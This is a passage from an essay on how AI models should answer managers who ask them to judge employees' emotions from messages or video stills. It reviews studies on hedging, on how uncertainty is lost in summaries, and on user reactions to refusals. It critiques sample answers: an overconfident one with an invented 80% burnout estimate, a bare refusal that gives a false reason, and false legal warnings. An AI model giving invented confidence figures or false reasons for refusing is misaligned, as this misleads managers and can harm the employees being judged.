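Questions without a right answer are closer to the one a manager asks about an employee's emotions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how much they agreed with contested opinions, before and after they read an AI's comment for or against each one. The share who sided with the AI rose from 50% to 65%. Across these and some factual questions, detailed comments in a neutral tone, neither hedged nor emphatic, changed people's beliefs the most. Models tended not to hedge unless the researchers told them to, so an assistant's ordinary style may be among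 its most persuasive.

People more often moved away from the AI's position after hedged comments, and many of those who did had misread which side it was on. A manager could similarly misread "it isn't clear that Dana is angry" as a polite way of saying that she is.

Explaining why an AI is uncertain may have little effect beyond that of stating the uncertainty. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was about a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale when the AI was less certain. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

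None of these experiments involved managers judging their own staff. A direct test would give managers the same messages with different replies, then record whether they planned to speak to the employee, do nothing or make a note in her file.

### From a chat reply to a dashboard

The person who reads a caveat may not be the one who acts on the answer. An invented example follows one reply through a company:

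| Stage | What the next reader sees |
|---|---|
| Chat reply | "Dana could be frustrated, but she may just be busy. Two messages aren't enough to tell." |
| Monthly summary | "Dana may be frustrated." |
| Spreadsheet column headed "Sentiment" | "Frustrated" |
| Manager's dashboard | "Frustrated staff: 4 of 12" |

The summary leaves out the other explanation and the reason for doubt, keeping only the word "may". The spreadsheet column has room only for a label, so "may" is lost too. The dashboard software then counts four people as frustrated, although each label was a guess.

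Researchers have measured how stated uncertainty is lost in summaries and rewrites, though not for emotions at work. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models rewrote texts repeatedly, and in one medical report "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed texts from one to another, and two-thirds of the tracked details disappeared within 20 rounds. Hedges and qualifiers disappeared quickly, while places, organisations and key people tended to survive.

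Models may be especially likely to drop informal expressions of doubt when they summarize text. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when a model condensed the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, it tended to remove conversational hedges and kept formal ones more often. The hedge in a manager's "I dunno, she seemed a bit off" is conversational, so a summary might leave it out.

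The spreadsheet step resembles what *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) calls "confidence laundering". One part of an AI system turns an uncertain judgement into a definite label or command, and later parts treat it as more reliable than it is. In the paper's experiments, passing on only the final decision hid the uncertainty behind it.

Nobody seems to have tracked an emotion label from a chat reply to an HR dashboard. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) offers a method researchers could borrow. It tests whether models that summarise patients' notes for the next clinician preserve the original uncertainty, and how often they turn a possible diagnosis into a definite one. An employer could run the same test on a few hundred hedged replies about invented employees, first after the replies are summarised and again after they are exported to a spreadsheet.

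A partial answer should stay accurate when summarized more reliably than a hedged one. If the assistant reports only that Dana has taken the last four client calls and wants someone else to take the next, a summary can drop every qualifier and still be true. Someone could still type "frustrated" into the spreadsheet, but that would be their own inference.

### How people take a refusal

Refusing avoids the problem of lost caveats, but people dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI's responses to 18 general questions. Some responses were correct, some were false, and for most participants either two or four were refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

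Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18, a short reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which wasn't statistically significant. If an assistant often refuses harmless questions, its explanations may therefore do less to satisfy users when it has a good reason to refuse.

Ratings of this kind can also influence how developers train models. Zheng and colleagues tested reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and found that several gave bare refusals their highest scores when the user had a harmful motive. The vague "partial compliance" that people preferred to other refusals often scored lowest. They also found that people's views of what the assistant should have done depended partly on what it did, so users' approval is weak evidence that a reply was right.

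It is less clear how a refusal affects trust in the assistant's other answers. Nahar and colleagues found that people rated those answers as no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that after an AI had declined to advise on some questions, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its other advice, while people who didn't accepted less. Nahar's average could hide a similar split. Many managers consider themselves experts on their own teams, so a refusal about Dana might lead them to trust the assistant more on other matters.

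These studies measured what people thought of refusals but didn't track what they did afterward. A manager whose assistant won't judge an employee's mood might ask the employee, guess, or try another product.

### Giving the true reason

When an assistant gives a reason for refusing, the manager learns what would change its answer. If it says "I can't tell from two messages", she may reasonably come back with two hundred. If its real objection is that Dana's feelings are private, the manager has needlessly exposed far more of Dana's correspondence, and the assistant must either refuse again for a new reason or give in.

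An assistant can also mislead a manager by telling her "This is illegal." As the European Commission reads the EU's ban on emotion inference, a manager in Paris who pastes in text isn't breaking it, and it is unclear whether California's law covers a single pasted thread. If she learns that the warning was wrong, she may ignore a correct one when she later uploads a video still. Where the law is unclear, the assistant can say so and suggest that she check with whoever handles employment law at her company.

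One way to find the true reason is to consider what the manager could change:

| If the manager could show that… | …the assistant should stop refusing if its only reason was |
|---|---|
| someone had validated the method for messages like Dana's | weak evidence |
| Dana had freely agreed to the analysis | privacy |
| the law where Dana works allowed it | the law |

If the assistant would still refuse after one of these changes, it has another reason and should give that one too. Sometimes the reason is that the developer's rules forbid the inference. An assistant from OpenAI, for example, shouldn't imply that weak science is the whole reason, because OpenAI's rule would apply even to a perfect method.

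Li and colleagues found that model families differed systematically in how they justified refusing harmful prompts. They also point out that citing inability places responsibility on the model, citing policy places it on an outside authority, and citing ethics places it on the person who asked. A false reason therefore also places responsibility on the wrong party.

Giving the true reason may reduce user satisfaction very little. Nahar and colleagues gave two reasons, too little information and conflicting information, and people were equally satisfied with either. But both reasons concerned evidence, so the result doesn't show how a manager would react to a reason based on privacy or the law.

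### Four answers about Dana

Take request 1 with the two messages from earlier: "As I said on Monday, it's in the folder" and "Can someone else take the client call? I've done the last four." The manager wants to know whether Dana is angry or burnt out. An overconfident assistant might write:

> Dana is showing clear signs of burnout. Her clipped tone suggests she resents you, and she is starting to withdraw from client work. I estimate an 80% chance of burnout.

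The 80% has no basis, because the assistant has no record of how often people who write like this are burnt out. The answer also treats a reasonable request about workload as a symptom and adds resentment of the manager, which neither message mentions. Any sentence in the answer would look damaging in Dana's file.

A vague answer seems safer:

> It's hard to say. Dana might be frustrated, tired or possibly burnt out, but everyone communicates differently. You may want to keep an eye on her.

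This answer doesn't explain why it is hard to say, so the manager can't tell whether she needs more messages, a better method or a different question. It still suggests three conditions, and the next summary could omit the "might" from any of them. "Keep an eye on her" encourages the manager to watch Dana instead of talking to her. The answer also leaves out the four client calls, the one thing the manager could fix that day.

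The bare refusal is the shortest:

> I can't help with that.

The refusal puts no label on Dana, which is an advantage over the first two. But the manager still has her suspicion, doesn't know what was wrong with her question, and may try rewording it. The refusal also isn't quite true, since the assistant could have helped with the workload.

A good partial answer could read:

> These messages don't show whether Dana is angry or burnt out. People write briefly for many reasons, and she could be both or neither. I wouldn't guess at her feelings even with more messages, because sharing them should be up to her. She does say she has taken the last four client calls and wants someone else to take this one. You could look at how the calls are divided, then ask her what would help.

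This reply deals with all three kinds of uncertainty without a percentage. Asking Dana addresses the doubt about her, the remark about brief messages addresses the method, and "both or neither" corrects the question. It gives both of the assistant's reasons for holding back, so the manager won't return with six months of chat logs. (An assistant that objected only to the weak evidence should leave out the sentence about privacy.)

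The phrase "these messages don't show" also correctly places the limit in the evidence, whereas "I can't tell" might suggest that a better model could. Kim and colleagues found that people who read first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's own limitations, while those who read impersonal ones more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. First-person hedges did more to stop people relying on a doubtful answer, but here the assistant gives no verdict to rely on.

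If the manager insists on a percentage, the assistant can tell her that any number would be invented.

### The same for the video stills

In request 3, a manager uploads stills from a video call and asks who is bored or hostile. The same four kinds of answer might look like this:

| Kind of answer | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | "Tom is hostile and Priya is bored." | Judges a lasting attitude from a fraction of a second |
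| Vague | "Tom may seem a little tense, though expressions can mislead." | Singles Tom out, and the caveat is easy to forget |
| Bare refusal | "I can't analyse pictures of people." | Gives a false reason if the assistant can describe the same pictures |
| Partial | "A still can't show whether someone is bored or hostile, so I won't single anyone out. If the meeting felt flat, you could ask everyone what they would change." | Names nobody and gives the manager something to do |

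Unlike Dana's messages, the stills contain no request that the manager could act on, so the partial answer leaves out what they show.

The assistant can also be firmer about the law. If it knows the people on the call work in the EU, it should add that the EU's ban covers this request. If it doesn't know where they work, it can decline anyway because a still image can't show how they feel.
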